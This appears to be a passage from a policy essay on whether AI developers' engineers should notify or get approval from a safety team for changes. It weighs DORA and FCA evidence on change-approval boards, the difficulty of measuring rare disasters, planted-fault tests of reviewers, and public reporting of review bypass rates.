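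The finding appeared in more than one set of surveys. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used survey data from 2014 to 2017. In that data, teams with outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered from failures more slowly, but their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

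DORA's explanation is plausible. If approval takes two weeks, engineers save up their changes and release them together. A large release is riskier and harder to repair, and managers may respond to the resulting failures by adding more approvals. DORA also argues that people far from a change may not understand its implications.

This is a serious objection to a duty of approval, because the safety team would be such an outside body. But the surveys show a correlation, and at least three other explanations could account for some of it. The first is that failures lead to approval boards. Octopus Deploy, which also opposes such boards, notes that companies sometimes introduce one after a series of failed releases. If so, teams with boards would have started with more failures than others, and an equal failure rate afterwards might mean that the board had helped.

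Old technology could also explain the result. The FCA found that firms with more outdated systems had more failed changes, and such firms may also be more likely to keep an approval board. Researchers can adjust for differences like these only if they measure them.

Finally, survey respondents may misjudge their own organisation. An engineer who resents the approval board may remember its delays better than the faults it caught, and she may never hear of a failure that another team had to repair. Most firms told the FCA that their change management was mature, yet changes were consistently among the main causes of the incidents they reported.

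The FCA's review used records from 23 firms as well as questionnaires, so it is a helpful check on the surveys. About 1.6 per cent of all changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8 per cent of major changes, the kind that usually went to a board. Firms send boards their most complicated changes, so the higher rate doesn't mean that boards make changes more dangerous. The FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better, as DORA would predict, but so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for longer. These results are also correlations, and they come from a small number of firms.

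Another survey, Forrester's *The New Change Management*, found that effective change management was strongly correlated with system availability. But sending every change to an advisory board, regardless of risk, was not correlated with availability or the rate of failed changes.

### Whether the software findings apply to rare, severe harm

The failed changes in these surveys are usually common, visible problems such as outages. A safety team exists mainly to prevent harms that may happen once in many thousands of changes. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, of which 1,000 cause ordinary failures and one causes a disaster. A review that prevents only the disaster reduces the failure rate from 10.01 to 10.00 per cent. No survey would detect this, even though the review might be worth far more than it cost.

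A company could not directly measure review's effect on disasters either. If one change in 10,000 causes severe harm and review halves that rate, the company would need about 470,000 changes with review and as many without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A company making 35,000 changes a year, the average in the FCA's sample, would need more than 26 years to make that many. We would therefore expect a lack of evidence that approval prevents disasters whether or not approval works.

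Some changes that harm an AI system would also never count as failed. For example, if an edit exposes a model's chain of thought to a grader, the service keeps running and the scores may improve.

These points weaken the objection, but they are not evidence that approval works. DORA's explanation for the delays doesn't depend on how severe the harm is. Engineers at an AI company who wait a week for each answer will also save up their changes, and a reviewer who doesn't understand a training system will miss rare faults as easily as common ones. A company that requires approval for everything would therefore probably have the problems that DORA found, and get little benefit in return for most of them.

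### What DORA recommends instead

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, so that nobody can release their own work unchecked. Automated tests and monitoring then catch faults early. DORA also advises companies to identify high-risk changes and give them extra scrutiny, and it considers treating all changes alike a mistake. Advisory boards would still handle "facilitating notification and coordination between teams" and decide difficult trade-offs between speed and risk.

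A duty to give notice fits this advice quite well, as does approval for a short list of dangerous changes. The disagreement is over who should review these changes. A colleague on the same team knows the code and can answer within the hour, so she is better at finding ordinary errors. But she has the same deadline as the engineer and may know nothing about the safety assessment. She would probably approve a sandbox's new connection to a package server if the packages arrived correctly. For changes like this, a company needs reviews from both the colleague and the safety team, with the colleague's first so that the safety team doesn't spend time on broken code.

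*Learning from Change* (2026) proposes giving engineers in a regulated IT organisation a score that predicts, before approval, whether a planned change will cause an incident. An AI company could use such a score to decide which notices to read first. But a program that learns from past incidents may not recognise a new kind, so a low score should not exempt a change from the duty.

The safety team should also measure the burden its reviews place on engineers. DORA suggests tracking the share of changes that need outside approval, how long they wait for it, and how confident engineers are that they know the steps. That confidence is easy to improve, and DORA found that teams performed better when they clearly understood the approval process, even if it was a traditional one. If waiting times rise and releases get larger, the company should shorten the list of changes that need approval before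 engineers start avoiding review.

### Testing the reviews directly

Since disasters are too rare to count, a company can test whether its reviewers catch planted faults. Someone outside the safety team writes 20 realistic notices, each with a known flaw, such as a "download-only" connection that also permits uploads, and mixes them with the real ones. Nobody carries out the planted changes. If the reviewers catch 14, their detection rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 48 to 85 per cent. The missed notices also show what the team needs to learn. Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests, but not when. The company should not use the results to rank individuals, or reviewers will start hunting for planted notices.

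For low-risk changes, a company can run an experiment. It could randomly send half of its routine prompt edits to a safety reviewer and the other half only to automated checks, then compare the faults staff find in each half over the following month. Random selection removes the problem with the DORA surveys, because it would spread fragile systems and careless teams evenly between the halves. If the reviewer finds nothing that the checks miss, the company can free her for harder work. It should not do this with changes that could cause severe and permanent harm, because the harm from a missed fault in the unreviewed half could outweigh the value of the result.

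### What AI developers have disclosed

AI developers' published figures about their reviews are related to these measures, but outsiders can't use them to calculate a bypass rate. The share of training tasks flagged at Anthropic describes task quality, and OpenAI's 15-minute alert in September 2026 describes detection speed. Neither figure shows how many changes engineers made without a required review.

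An outside evaluator could find that number. METR may be able to at Anthropic, but OpenAI's embedded pilots cover other subjects, and the audits Illinois will require may not cover it. The terms announced so far do not show whether anyone outside either company has audited that company's change reviews.

A developer could publish the basic results without revealing what any of the changes were. It would need to give the number of reportable changes, the sample size, the number of bypasses, how many of those needed approval, and who did the counting. It should also publish the list of the kinds of change that require notice, because a company can get a bypass rate of zero by requiring notice of very few changes.
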